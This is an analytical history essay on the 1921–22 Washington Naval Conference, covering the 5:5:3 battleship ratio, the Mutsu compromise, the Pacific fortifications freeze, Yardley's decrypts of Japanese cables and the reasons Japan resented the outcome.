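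Warren had also heard what Uchida told the Privy Council, the senior body that advised the emperor on treaties. Uchida said that Britain, the United States and France would have to stand together, and that Japan must not be isolated. The government had therefore taken the ratio from the naval experts and left it to the delegation to settle as part of a larger question. He did not mention 60 or 70 per cent. The councillors understood that Japan would not insist on 70, and none of them raised it. When they asked about the British alliance, Uchida answered that Japan no longer needed it now that Germany and Russia had ceased to be first-rank powers.

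Warren's account of the council is second-hand, but he had learned the government's policy from Uchida himself. The admirals had reasoned from a future battle, while Uchida started from Japan's relations with the other powers. By that reasoning, an extra ten percentage points in the battleship ratio mattered less than a place in the agreement.

The decision soon leaked. On 7 December, New Zealand's Hokitika Guardian printed *Naval Ratio* (1921), a cable from New York. It cited a United Press correspondent in Tokyo who had heard on good authority that the Japanese government's advisory council on foreign policy had approved 5:5:3.

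Japan's formal acceptance of the ratio reached Washington that week. The Australian Press Association reported that it came with an earnest plea from Katō to keep the *Mutsu*. It called the acceptance "unconditional", which is misleading. Japan had stopped asking for a different ratio, but Uchida had agreed to yield as part of a wider settlement that covered fortifications, and Hughes had already said he would consider a freeze on those terms.

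### The *Mutsu*

Hughes's plan left each of the three navies with one recently completed capital ship: the American *Maryland*, the British *Hood* and the Japanese *Nagato*. Hughes had listed the *Nagato*'s sister ship, the *Mutsu*, among the unfinished ships to be scrapped. On 2 December Katō told him that she had been practically complete for months, that she had steamed 500 miles under her own power, and that the navy had commissioned her two days earlier. By that account, Hughes had been only narrowly right to call her unfinished on 12 November.

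A single ship mattered because navies prized modern designs that drew on the lessons of Jutland, and few such ships existed. If Japan kept the *Mutsu* and nobody else added a ship, Japan would have two such ships to America's one, regardless of the fleets' total tonnage.

The Navy General Board, a naval history site, reconstructs the bargaining from the minutes that Maurice Hankey took for the British. It dates the deadlock over the *Mutsu* to 30 November and has the delegates agreeing on 5:5:3 by then. That date is too early for the agreement, because Katō was still arguing for 70 per cent on 2 December. The site's account of the later meetings is more useful.

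When the three men met on 12 December, Hughes made it clear that if Japan kept the ship, the United States and Britain would "have to build". The next day he proposed that the Americans finish two battleships already under construction, the *Colorado* and the *Washington*. (He later replaced the *Washington* with the *West Virginia*, on the principle that the yards should finish whichever ship had cost the most so far.)

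Balfour objected that Britain had no comparable ship. The *Hood* was designed before Jutland, and although her designers had altered her as far as they could, they would have designed a different ship after the battle. He proposed that Britain build two of the four huge battlecruisers it had ordered in 1921, and offered to scrap extra old ships in exchange. Katō had no instructions from Tokyo but said he was willing to risk agreeing. He probably wanted the *Mutsu* as a counterweight to the American fleet and did not much mind what Britain built.

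Hughes objected to the British battlecruisers because they would have displaced well over 40,000 tons each, which would have upset the equality with Britain that he had come to secure. He wanted a limit of 35,000 tons. Balfour answered that Britain needed the extra tonnage because its older ships were inferior. The three agreed on little that day, apart from not talking to the newspapers. On the 14th the Australian Press Association reported that the United States had agreed to let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, and by the 15th another of its cables, *Completing the Plans*, had outlined the whole exchange.

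They settled it in two sessions on 14 December. Balfour offered to scrap four older battleships in exchange for keeping two of the big new ones. Hughes asked him to scrap the battlecruiser *Tiger* as well. In the end Balfour gave up the battlecruiser design and accepted two new ships of 35,000 tons, and Britain would scrap four old battleships when the new ships were ready. The next day Hughes read the terms to a subcommittee of fifteen delegates.

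| Modern capital ships | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes's plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| If Japan alone had added a ship | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agreement of 15 December | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The table counts the *Hood* as modern, which Balfour would have disputed. By that count, Japan went from equality with the United States in modern ships under Hughes's plan to two-thirds of the American number. Across the whole fleet, the extra American ships lowered Japan's tonnage to about 57 per cent of the American total. Katō had saved a ship that mattered to the Japanese public, but in exchange he let the United States and Britain build.

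Judgements differ on how well Britain did in the exchange. The Navy General Board describes the 35,000-ton limit as a significant American victory, though one softened by Britain's sole right to start new capital ships during the building halt. According to the same account, Britain had ordered the four battlecruisers shortly before the conference only as bargaining chips, and the Treasury never meant to pay for them. If so, Balfour had exchanged two ships that existed only on paper for two that his navy would get. Ferris also thinks that the British outmanoeuvred the Americans on the details.

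### Which islands?

The delegates still had to agree which places the freeze on fortifications would cover, and this took them into the new year. On 2 December Katō had asked the United States to include Hawaii along with Guam and the Philippines. For Japan he offered "four islands", in the wording of the minutes, which list only Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores and Oshima.

Both lists changed. In the final text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, the American list leaves out Hawaii, so the United States could keep developing its main base in the central Pacific. The Japanese list grew to include the Kurile, Bonin and Loochoo (Ryukyu) islands. The Japanese government resisted naming the Bonins and Amami-Oshima because it regarded them as part of Japan proper, not outlying possessions. That position was awkward to defend because Katō himself had offered Oshima in early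 December, and the government eventually gave way.

Hughes had wanted every party to the four-power treaty to accept the freeze, but France stayed out, so the article bound only the United States, the British Empire and Japan. The subcommittee went through the final wording of the naval treaty on 30 January, a week before the signing.

### Yardley's decrypts

Hughes had a source of information that neither Katō nor Balfour knew about, a small codebreaking bureau in New York run by Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk. The State and War Departments paid for the bureau from secret funds, and telegraph companies supplied it with copies of foreign governments' cables. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a short biography from the NSA, says that he and a staff of fourteen produced several thousand translations during the three months of the conference.

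Yardley's codebreakers had been reading Japanese diplomatic telegrams since early 1920. Japan changed its codes often and had hired a Polish expert to improve them. *The American Black Chamber*, Yardley's memoir (1931), describes one of the harder codes, which he counted as the sixteenth Japanese code they had broken. The Japanese sent their messages in groups of ten letters, which hid where one code word ended and the next began. Earlier codes had used words of two or four letters, but every way the analysts tried to divide these groups failed. Eventually they found that the Japanese had mixed in three-letter words. Within forty days of receiving the first messages, they were reading current telegrams almost as fast as the Japanese were.

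On 28 November, Tokyo sent Katō telegram number 700, which later made Yardley famous. Yardley's bureau received, decoded and translated it on 2 December. Tokyo told Katō to "avoid any clash with Great Britain and America, especially America" over arms limitation. According to NSA's biography, it also authorised him to accept 5:5:3 if the other powers pressed him. Yardley called this the most important and far-reaching telegram his bureau ever handled, and compared the advantage it gave to seeing an opponent's hole card in stud poker.

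Yardley's employers were certainly grateful. His staff received a Christmas bonus, Hughes wrote a letter of appreciation, and in 1923 the army gave Yardley its Distinguished Service Medal, though the citation mentioned only his wartime work. *Yardley and Yap*, another short article by the NSA's historians, gives his bureau full credit for the American discovery that Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were asking for.

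The dates make that claim look too strong, because Hughes had probably taken his position twice before he saw telegram number 700. He called the 60 per cent ratio "essential" in a November telegram, before Tokyo had sent Katō his instructions, and on 2 December he again refused to change it. In a master's thesis, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, Markle (1985) found that decrypts were between one day and two weeks old when they reached Hughes. He is therefore unlikely to have seen number 700 before he met Katō on 2 December.

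He also did not depend on it for long. Within days Uchida told the American ambassador much the same thing in person, and by 7 December a newspaper in a small New Zealand town had printed it. Ferris adds that the *New York Times* had guessed the lowest ratio that Japan would accept. He thinks 5:5:3 might have emerged without codebreaking, because Britain and the United States both demanded it and had strong bargaining positions, but he allows that the decrypts helped the Americans push Japan down to that figure.

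The decrypts probably gave Hughes confidence. When Katō made his moving appeal on 2 December, he had very likely already received permission to accept 60 per cent. A negotiator who took his distress at face value might have offered 65 per cent to save the conference, but Hughes had less reason to. Markle similarly concludes that the intercepts mostly confirmed what Hughes had decided before the conference, and that they agreed with signs from the previous summer that Japan was willing to compromise. Neither historian can prove much more than this, since no record has come to light of Hughes explaining how a particular telegram affected him.

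The poker comparison also leaves out Hughes's concessions. A player who knows he holds the better hand has no need to offer his opponent anything to fold, but Hughes secured the 60 per cent ratio at least partly by giving Japan the freeze on fortifications and letting it keep the *Mutsu*. He may have thought both concessions were minor, or he may have wanted a treaty that Katō could defend at home.

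Codebreaking also did little to help the Americans and the British against each other. London's codebreakers were better than Yardley's and read the major Japanese codes, but Tokyo sent its key instructions to Washington over cables that Britain could not tap. Ferris finds that Yardley's bureau could get copies of the telegrams between Balfour and London but rarely broke anything beyond a routine British code. This is hard to reconcile with Yardley's own book, which reproduces a page from a British Foreign Office code in use during the conference and says about 3,500 words had been identified, in a code of perhaps 10,000. A partly solved code may still have been of little practical use.

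Yardley wrote the book because he needed money. The bureau had closed in 1929 because the State Department withdrew its support, and he published his account two years later. An American army officer who reviewed the book in June 1931 found many exaggerations about Yardley's own role but judged the basic facts correct. Federal agents seized his next manuscript, *Japanese Diplomatic Secrets*, before publication. It contained the decoded messages from the conference and remained in the Justice Department's files for about fifty years.

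In Japan, where the book appeared in translation the same year, it sold better than in the United States. The press attacked the Americans for reading the telegrams of a delegation they had invited, and the Japanese foreign ministry for using codes the Americans could break. Naval officers who had never accepted 60 per cent could now blame the ratio on an intercepted telegram, although their government had decided to yield before the codebreakers in New York decoded it.

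## What did each side give up, and who came out ahead?

Hughes's opening plan would have removed about 1.88 million tons of capital ships from the three largest navies: 846,000 American, 583,000 British and 449,000 Japanese. These totals combine different kinds of loss. They include old battleships that could still put to sea, half-built hulls that had cost a great deal of money but could not yet fight, and ships that had only been ordered.

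### Ships and tons

The plan, as printed in the Senate document of 1921, covered 30 American ships, 23 British and 17 Japanese. The treaty columns in the table below are Hughes's figures adjusted for the changes that followed when Japan kept the *Mutsu*.

| Tons given up | US, plan | US, treaty | Britain, plan | Britain, treaty | Japan, plan | Japan, treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships | 227,740 | 267,740 | 411,375 | about 503,000 | 159,828 | about 181,000 |
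| Ships under construction | 618,000 | 552,800 | 0 | 0 | 289,100 | 255,300 |
| Ships ordered but not begun | 0 | 0 | 172,000 | 102,000 | in the row above | in the row above |
| Total | 845,740 | 820,540 | 583,375 | about 605,000 | 448,928 | about 436,000 |
| Share of all tonnage, built and unbuilt | 63% | 61% | 50% | 52% | 61% | 59% |

The United States finished two ships of 32,600 tons each and scrapped two old ones of 20,000 tons each. Japan kept the *Mutsu* (33,800 tons) and gave up the *Settsu* (about 20,800). Britain abandoned four battlecruisers but gained the right to build two ships of 35,000 tons each, so the table lists the difference, 102,000 tons. In return, Britain had to scrap four more old battleships, totalling 91,500 tons, when the new ships were ready. The calculation leaves out a swap between two British ships of similar size, the *Erin* and the *Thunderer*.

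Other published totals differ. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) takes its figures from a 1968 study by Richard Dean Burns and Donald Urquidi, and puts the final cuts at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. The Japanese figure equals Hughes's total minus the *Mutsu*, so it probably leaves out the *Settsu*. The American figure is harder to derive from the treaty's lists. In July 1922, Salmond still gave the American loss as 845,740 tons, although by then the United States was keeping two of the ships in that total.

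Most of the finished ships were worth little in battle. In an April 1922 article that dismissed the quarrel over the ratio, William Howard Gardiner (whom Teaching American History credits as the author) called almost all of them too old, too slow or too weakly armed for a modern battle fleet. He wrote that some American naval authorities had wanted for years to dispose of fifteen of the seventeen old American battleships because the navy would be more efficient without them. Britain gave up the most old tonnage, but Hughes noted in his plan that Britain had already scrapped some of the ships listed. A few of the British losses were still painful, including the battlecruiser *New Zealand*, a gift from that dominion. Salmond understood that the Admiralty would send some relics of the ship to Wellington.

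The unfinished ships were a greater loss. They would have been the strongest in either fleet, and the United States had already spent heavily on its fifteen. Of Japan's seven, the *Mutsu* was afloat and four were under construction. For the other two, the yards had collected material but not yet laid keels.

The countries lost least by giving up ships that existed only on paper. Britain had spent some money on its four battlecruisers, but by abandoning them it avoided a bill that Salmond put at about £10 million a ship. Japan also abandoned the last eight ships of its eight-eight programme. Hughes gave it no credit for these because work on them had not begun, so they are not in the totals.

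Article IX of the treaty let each power convert two ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States built the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* from two unfinished battlecruisers, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both on Hughes's scrapping list.

### Article XIX

The United States also gave up the right to build bases in the western Pacific. Under Article XIX, the United States, the British Empire and Japan agreed to keep fortifications and naval bases in certain territories as they were on the day the treaty was signed. The article, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, banned new fortifications or bases in those territories, any increase in facilities for repairing and maintaining naval forces, and any increase in coast defences. Garrisons could still repair and replace worn-out weapons and equipment as was customary in peacetime.

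The article drew a different boundary for each power:

| | Frozen | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | All other Pacific islands it held or might later acquire, including the Aleutians | Hawaii; islands next to the coasts of the United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
| British Empire | Hong Kong, and Pacific islands east of 110° east that it held or might later acquire | Islands next to the coast of Canada; Australia and its territories; New Zealand |
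| Japan | The Kurile, Bonin and Loochoo islands, Amami-Oshima, Formosa, the Pescadores, and any Pacific islands it might later acquire | Everything not listed, including the main home islands |

The text covers Guam and the Philippines, though not by name, because they were American islands in the Pacific outside the exempt areas. Singapore, at about 104° east, lay just west of the British line, so Britain remained free to build a major base there. New Zealand itself was exempt, but Salmond read the article as covering its possessions, the Cook Islands and Western Samoa.

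The freeze exempted large parts of the Pacific and did not bind France and Italy, although both signed the treaty. Accounts often miss these limits. Arms Control Wonk, for example, calls the freeze a pledge by "the signatories" about the Pacific. Gardiner errs the other way by discussing only the American islands. The freeze did constrain Japan, because it barred new fortifications on the island chains running north and south from the home islands. These terms were contentious in Tokyo. A press cable of January 1922, *World Problems*, reported that Takahashi, by then prime minister, and the delegate Shidehara Kijūrō had urged the cabinet's advisory council to accept the British and American terms on fortifications, because otherwise the whole naval agreement might fail.

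Japan's list did not include the Marshall, Caroline and Palau islands, which Japan had taken from Germany and governed under a League of Nations mandate. They lay close to the route from Hawaii to the Philippines. The mandate already banned fortifications there, as New Zealand's mandate did in Western Samoa.

The three powers gave up sites of unequal value. Japan kept its great naval bases at home, less than 1,400 miles from both Guam and the Philippines. The nearest base the US Navy could enlarge was in Hawaii, 3,300 miles from Guam and nearly 5,000 from Manila. Salmond explained that the limits on bases were meant to stop any of the three from using new ones to shorten "the effective distance" between itself and the others. This helped Japan most, because it was already close to the places in dispute.

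### How the freeze raised the value of 60 per cent

Gardiner put the useful range of a battle fleet at about 2,000 miles from its base. From Hawaii, a fleet could reach Guam if it was sure of finding fuel there, but it could not reach the Philippines without refuelling. A defended Guam would therefore have let the Americans relieve the Philippines and cut the routes between Japan and its mandated islands. Gardiner thought that if Guam was undefended, it and most of the Philippines would fall to Japan in about the first two weeks of a war, and that the United States would need about three years to win back a base in the region.

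To illustrate what the freeze was worth to Japan, suppose that with a base at Guam, nine out of every ten American battleships would have arrived fit to fight. A Japanese fleet at 70 per cent would have met those nine ships with seven, or 78 per cent of the American strength in battle. If only seven of the ten would have arrived fit to fight without the base, a Japanese fleet at 60 per cent would have met them with six, or 86 per cent. On these numbers, Japan was safer with 60 per cent and the freeze than with 70 per cent and an American base at Guam.

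The freeze made up for the missing ten percentage points if it reduced the number of American ships arriving by at least one-seventh, because six is one-seventh less than seven. This holds however many ships would otherwise have arrived. If nine would have arrived from a good base, the freeze had to cut that number to about 7.7. Given the distances, this was quite likely in a war fought near the Philippines or Japan. In a battle near Hawaii, the freeze made no difference, so Japan would have had only 60 per cent of American strength.

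The historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Arms Control Wonk quotes, similarly concluded that Japan, with 40 per cent fewer capital ships and carriers than the United States, was unlikely to succeed in an invasion across the eastern Pacific, while the freeze made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult. He thought this gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

All of this assumes that the United States would otherwise have built the bases, which is doubtful. It had held Guam and the Philippines since 1898 and had never turned either into a base that could support the battle fleet. Gardiner admits that even San Francisco and Hawaii did not yet have adequate facilities, though the treaty left both open to development. In the 1936 discussion that Pell recorded, Admiral William Standley called it absurd to talk of fortifying the Philippines after 38 years of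 failing to do so. General Stanley Embick added that the army considered the islands indefensible, and that Corregidor, the fortified island in Manila Bay, was merely a refuge where the flag might be kept flying.

These officers spoke fourteen years after the treaty, when the freeze itself had kept the defences weak, so their opinion is imperfect evidence about 1922. But for the first 24 of those 38 years, no treaty had prevented fortification. Ending the American right to fortify was therefore worth more to Japan, which had to plan for the possibility, than keeping it was to an American government that was unlikely to pay for the work.

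### The alliance and the Four-Power Treaty

Britain accepted equality with the American battle fleet after more than a century as the strongest naval power, and let its alliance with Japan lapse. Salmond wrote that the alliance had outlived its purpose and that other powers viewed it with suspicion and dislike, but that the British government was reluctant to drop a partner of twenty years. The government hoped to merge the alliance into a wider arrangement. According to Teaching American History's text of Gardiner's article, British leaders had particularly hoped to bring in the United States as a third ally.

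They got much less than that. The Four-Power Treaty, which Britain, the United States, Japan and France signed on 13 December 1921, covered only islands in the Pacific and had two operative provisions. If two signatories had a dispute over their rights in those islands, all four would meet to settle it. If an outside power threatened those rights, the four would consult about what to do, together or separately. The main difference from the old alliance was that no signatory had to fight for another.

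The treaty ran for ten years, and after that any member could end it with a year's notice. It covered Australia and New Zealand and, as first signed, Japan's main islands. The Japanese government wanted the same treatment as the other powers, whose home territory was outside the treaty, so an amendment in February 1922 removed the main islands.

Japan gave up a military ally in exchange for a right to be consulted. The loss was larger than Uchida had acknowledged when he told the Privy Council that Japan could do without the alliance. The alliance had made Britain and the United States unlikely to act together against Japan, and nothing in the new treaty did the same.

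Afterwards, Britain's position in Asia depended more on Japanese goodwill. Britain had lost Japan as an ally, could not strengthen Hong Kong's defences and had not yet built a base at Singapore. In exchange, it removed a cause of friction with the United States, which mattered more to London than anything Japan could offer.

### Japan's concessions in China

Japan also gave up territory. In 1898 Germany had obtained railway concessions and a 99-year lease on part of the Chinese province of Shantung (now Shandong), including the bay of Kiaochow. Japan captured the area in 1914, and the Treaty of Versailles gave Japan Germany's rights there, so China refused to sign the treaty. At Washington, Chinese and Japanese delegates negotiated outside the conference, with American and British representatives in the room. After long and difficult talks, Japan agreed to terms for returning the leased territory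 and giving up its economic interests there.

The nine powers with interests in China, including Japan, also signed a treaty to respect China's independence and territory and to give all nations equal opportunities for trade there. This was a much weaker commitment than the Shantung agreement. Several of the accompanying resolutions only set up commissions, including one to report on whether foreign troops should leave. Japan kept its larger holdings in Manchuria. Gardiner correctly noted that the trade promises were so detailed that a government could hardly evade them without openly breaking them, but he pointed to no means of dealing with such a breach.

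American leaders had nevertheless counted on these promises when they accepted the naval terms. According to Pell's 1936 record, the diplomat Norman Davis said the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of political stability, and had received extreme instability instead.

### Rival verdicts

Gardiner thought Japan had won "an unprecedented naval victory". In his view, the scrapped ships hardly mattered because most were obsolete, and the ratio mattered little because an American fleet of any size was powerless in the Far East without a base. He compared such a fleet to a gun firing at a target at twice its range. The treaty therefore left Japan fully armed in its own region and everyone else nearly disarmed there.

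He was right about the geography but overstated the loss, because he measured it against a fortified Guam that did not exist. He conceded that Japan badly needed relief, since it had been spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy, while the United States spent less than a tenth. He did not condemn the whole settlement, but called the western Pacific an experiment in relying on agreements alone and thought its value would depend on what Japan did with its new freedom.

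Japanese critics of the treaty considered the same terms a defeat, because 60 per cent was below the minimum their navy thought it needed for defence. They and Gardiner were partly answering different questions. Gardiner asked who would control the waters around the Philippines in the first months of a war, while the critics asked whether Japan could defeat the whole American fleet when it eventually arrived.

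A century later, Ferris also judges that Japan did better in naval matters than Britain or the United States, and that its real sacrifice was on the Asian mainland. His main reason is that Japan was the weakest of the three and would have fallen much further behind if the building race had continued. He adds that Japan scrapped far fewer ships than either of the others, in both absolute and relative terms. The tonnages support the absolute claim but not the relative one. Japan gave up 59 per cent of its built and unbuilt tonnage, almost the same share as the United States and more than Britain. Counting only finished ships, Japan and the United States each gave up about 37 per cent, and Britain about half.

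Ferris also reports that the American and British navies privately agreed that the treaty had left Britain notably stronger at sea. Britain began with almost 80,000 more tons of capital ships than the United States, and the treaty let it build two new ones that drew on wartime experience. In October 1922 the *Baltimore Sun*, in an article reprinted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, predicted that the American battle fleet would be slightly ahead for a short time after the *Colorado* and *West Virginia* joined it, but would fall behind once the new British ships were ready. Salmond expected the two new British ships and the *Hood* to be the most powerful warships in the world.

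Yet Britain had given up a claim to a larger fleet than the United States. Salmond observed that a ratio based on each country's need for naval defence would have favoured Britain, while one based on wealth would have favoured the United States. Britain could no longer easily afford the larger fleet it could still justify. The United States also gave up an advantage by agreeing to equality, since it could afford a larger fleet than Britain's, but it had not yet decided to pay for one.

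### What would Congress have paid for?

Who came out ahead depends on what the three powers would have built without a treaty. If Congress had paid to finish all fifteen ships and Japan had finished all six that it gave up, Japan's modern fleet would have been about 50 per cent of the size of the American one. If Congress had paid to finish none and Japan had still finished all six, Japan would have had the larger fleet, with about 557,000 tons to America's 501,000.

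Under the treaty, Japan had about 57 per cent of the American tonnage once the two permitted American ships were complete. The following table shows how much construction Congress would have had to fund for Japan to have the same share without a treaty. If Congress had funded more than that, Japan would have been worse off without the treaty. The calculation counts the ships each country kept in 1922 and adds the unfinished tonnage it might have completed.

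| Japan completes | Japan's fleet, tons | Unfinished American tonnage that leaves Japan at 57% | Approximate number of the fifteen American ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of its six ships | 301,000 | 25,000 | 1 |
| Half of their tonnage | 429,000 | 248,000 | 6 |
| All six | 557,000 | 471,000 | 11 or 12 |

Congress would probably have finished some of the fifteen ships. The *Colorado* and the *Washington* were about 90 per cent complete, according to a cable in Papers Past, and abandoning them without getting anything in return would have been hard to defend. Congress is much less likely to have finished eleven or twelve. It had already voted overwhelmingly for Borah's call for a conference, and for years after the treaty it showed little interest in naval spending, even on types of ship that the treaty did not limit in number. Andrade concludes in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament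 Era, 1921-1937* that American naval strategists found it far easier to adjust to the treaty limits than to put up with neglect by Congress.

Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to the London conference of 1930, likewise wrote later that Congress and the president, with public support, had prevented the building of warships, and that the treaty he negotiated there had not. He had his own record to defend, however. All the evidence from after 1922 also has a weakness, because the Washington treaty was already limiting the Japanese battle fleet. Without that limit, a few new Japanese battleships might have frightened Congress into paying for more American ones.

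Ferris thinks Japan would have lost a lot of ground in a continued race, but he also describes an American government unwilling to spend on sea power. Both can be true only if Americans would have changed their minds without a treaty. Japan's finances make his conclusion easier to accept. Katō had told his government that it could not keep up the programme, and if Japan had completed only half of its unfinished tonnage, six American ships would have been enough to leave it worse off than the treaty did.

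Without a treaty, Japan's share would therefore most likely have been close to 57 per cent, but both countries would have spent much more to reach that point, and nothing would have stopped the Americans from fortifying Guam later. If so, the treaty mainly saved Japan money and made it more secure, and raised its relative tonnage only a little. The United States gave up ships and bases that it mostly would not have paid for, and it received a limit on Japanese building, the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance and Japan's withdrawal from Shantung.

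Britain had the most to fear if Congress did fund the fifteen new American ships. They would have faced the *Hood* and, at best, four battlecruisers that the Treasury may never have intended to finance. Salmond also warned that a power that sees a rival growing stronger each year may be tempted "to strike before it is too late".

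## Why did Japan resent the ratio?

Japanese critics of the treaty made three complaints. Naval officers thought that a fleet 60 per cent the size of the American one could not defend the country. Others objected that the treaty put Japan's lower rank in writing, less than three years after the Western powers had refused to endorse racial equality. Some also believed that Britain and the United States had worked together to impose the ratio.

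Each complaint called for a different remedy. More ships would have eased Japan's worry about defence, but only equality, or no ratio at all, could have removed the insult of a lower rank. A more open negotiation might have reduced the sense of coercion even if the ratio had stayed at 60 per cent.

### Too few ships

Japan's naval planners had treated 70 per cent as the minimum for defence since 1907. Sadao Asada's chapter *From Washington to London* (1994), in Goldstein and Maurer, reports that naval officers in all five countries received the treaty coolly, but that hostility was strongest in Japan. Officers there thought the government had abandoned the principles on which they had planned their fleet for fifteen years.

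Civilians could follow a simpler version of the argument. On the day Hughes presented his plan, Kawakami argued in *Japan's Pacific Policy* (1922) that a country rich in money and raw materials could scrap half a million tons of warships and start a huge new building programme the next day, but Japan could not. Japan's own ore, including Korea's, yielded about 160,000 tons of pig iron a year, while the country used about 1.3 million tons of iron and steel. When the United States stopped exporting steel in July 1917, work nearly stopped on 300,000 tons of merchant ships in Japanese yards.

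Kawakami was right that Japan's shortage of steel would make it harder to replace the ships it scrapped. But the shortage would also have held Japan back in a building race, so his figures support limiting all three navies at least as well as they support a larger Japanese share.

The freeze on fortifications was some compensation, but it did not satisfy the officers who commanded the ships. Katō Kanji took command of the Combined Fleet, Japan's main naval force, in December 1926 and tried to make up for the missing battleships with relentless night exercises. In August 1927, four cruisers collided in the dark, with 120 casualties. According to Asada, Katō then told his commanders to do even more of the training that the navy had devoted itself to since accepting the ratio.

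The treaty also damaged careers. Asada finds that cuts in personnel caused more discontent than the scrapping of ships. The Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. Three of the young officers involved in the plot of 15 May 1932, in which Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi was murdered, came from classes that had felt the cuts keenly. A ratio of 70 per cent would have saved some posts, but any treaty that stopped the eight-eight programme would have eliminated many.

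### A lower rank

At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan asked for a statement of racial equality in the preamble to the League of Nations Covenant. Australia and the United States saw this as a way to open their countries to Japanese immigrants. Britain opposed it too, partly because of Australian pressure, and President Wilson blocked it by requiring a unanimous vote. The Japanese delegate Makino Nobuaki warned that pride was "one of the most forceful and sometimes uncontrollable causes of human action" (quoted in Oh, 2025, *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*).

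The proposal was narrower than it sounded. Oh cites the historian Naoko Shimazu, who concluded that Japan mainly wanted a secure position beside Britain and the United States. Japan itself did not treat Chinese or Koreans as equals.

Katō Kanji claimed equality in warships as a sovereign right and complained that the Americans were dictating an "unequal treaty". The Japanese used that term for the agreements that Western governments had forced on the country in the 1850s and 1860s, which Japan had spent decades getting rid of. In a cable to Tokyo on 4 December 1921, Katō called submission an "unbearable humiliation".

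This argument does not fit well with Japan's demand for 70 per cent, because if a lower number was humiliating in itself, 70 was humiliating too, only slightly less so. Katō answered that 70 was the largest concession Japan could make, but that is a judgement about defence and does not resolve the question of honour.

The treaty also gave Japan standing. Japan's capital-ship allowance was nearly twice that of France or Italy, and Japan had negotiated the main terms with Britain and the United States while France and Italy waited. Oh argues that Japanese leaders accepted a smaller fleet partly because belonging to this group of three showed that Japan was among the most "civilised" nations. A diplomat could therefore see the ratio as a success even if an admiral found it insulting.

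*Japan Resents the Washington Setback* (1922), a bitter Japanese commentary in the American document collection *The American Spirit*, says that Japan had "her hands and feet cut off in Washington." The writer accused Japan's leaders of ignoring racial discrimination in America because they were afraid of Western peoples. The online copy gives no author or original publication, so it is hard to know whom the writer spoke for.

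Yet he said little about the ratio. He noted that the navy would have no more than 60 per cent of American strength and concluded that Japan must find a way to improve relations with America. He was angry mostly about the end of the British alliance. He described the four-power treaty that replaced it as a court in which Britain could not oppose the United States, so that every verdict would favour the Americans.

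The complaint about rank grew stronger in 1924, when Congress passed an Immigration Act that excluded everyone ineligible for citizenship, including the Japanese. The act ended an arrangement dating from 1908, under which Japan voluntarily restricted emigration to the United States and the Americans did not bar Japanese immigrants by law. Protests against the act broke out across Japan.

Ten years later, in November 1934, Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London, told the American diplomat Norman Davis that the Act was the real cause of Japanese hostility to the ratio. He said his countrymen saw the Act as an attempt "to brand them as an inferior race" and thought the ratio reflected the same attitude. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed this as "a smoke screen", according to letters that Oh quotes.

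Matsudaira cannot have been right that the Act caused the hostility, because the navy had opposed the ratio for more than two years before it passed. He was also arguing for Japan, which by then was demanding equality. But Roosevelt went too far in the other direction. People did protest in 1924, and a law that singled out the Japanese made it easier to see the ratio as an insult, even though Hughes had derived it from tonnage.

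### Two powers against one

In his cable of 4 December, Katō Kanji also complained of "Anglo-American oppression". He was bitter that the delegates of Britain, Japan's ally, had sided with the Americans. *Limited Navies*, a press report of 29 November from Papers Past, confirms that the British delegates fully supported the American position on the ratio.

In January 1922 Katō Tomosaburō cabled Tokyo to reject the accusation of Anglo-American coercion, calling it "a fantasy which has never even occurred to us". He had already accepted the ratio and had to defend that decision, so he was not a neutral judge.

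Britain and the United States agreed on the size of the Japanese fleet, and Katō Tomosaburō faced joint pressure from them in the negotiations. The evidence does not support the idea that they had plotted this before the conference. Hughes had given neither the British nor the Japanese any warning of his proposal, and the British quarrelled with him over their own new ships.

Some Japanese also thought the Americans had applied their rules unevenly. Kawakami noted that Hughes gave Britain credit for abandoning four ships it had not begun, for which Parliament had provided only about $2.5 million. Hughes gave Japan no credit for two battleships, the *Kii* and the *Owari*, on which it had already spent $15 million. Counting them would have raised Japan's sacrifice from about 449,000 tons to 536,000. This was inconsistent, but it affected only how generous Japan appeared, since Japan could not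 have kept either ship under Hughes's plan.

The navy's planning reflected its belief that Japan had been coerced at Washington. In the mid-1920s its committee on arms limitation drew up lessons from that conference for a second one. The committee concluded that Japan should fix its demands early, win recognition of them before the talks began, prepare public opinion at home, and take the greatest care never again to face the British and Americans together. Japanese delegates at Geneva in 1927 still feared this, even while the British and Americans were quarrelling over cruisers. Asada considers the fear excessive and traces it to the delegates' memory of Washington.

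Some naval officers also resented how the decision was made. Japanese institutions normally reached decisions by consensus, but the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, ignored or overruled his advisers. Katō Kanji tried to bypass him by ordering a telegraph officer to send a dissenting report to the Naval General Staff, the body responsible for war plans. The minister had anticipated this and had already used his own private channel to secure the support of the government and of Tōgō Heihachirō, the admiral who had won the Battle of Tsushima. Years later, Admiral Yamamoto Eisuke was still complaining of Katō Tomosaburō's "despotic" rule.

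### The two Katōs

Both Katōs believed that the United States could build far more warships than Japan. They drew opposite conclusions from it.

Katō Kanji feared what American factories would build once a war had begun. The United States could manage with a small navy in peacetime because it could build more ships later. An equal limit would therefore have favoured the Americans, and the 5:3 ratio favoured them even more.

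Katō Tomosaburō answered that Japan could not keep up in peacetime either. According to Oh, he added in December 1921 that the United States was the only country that could lend Japan money. A government that needed American loans could not easily fight America, or even threaten to. He conceded that the other Katō's position was "quite proper if viewed only from the standpoint of naval defense", but thought that national security also depended on industry, trade and good relations with the United States and Britain.

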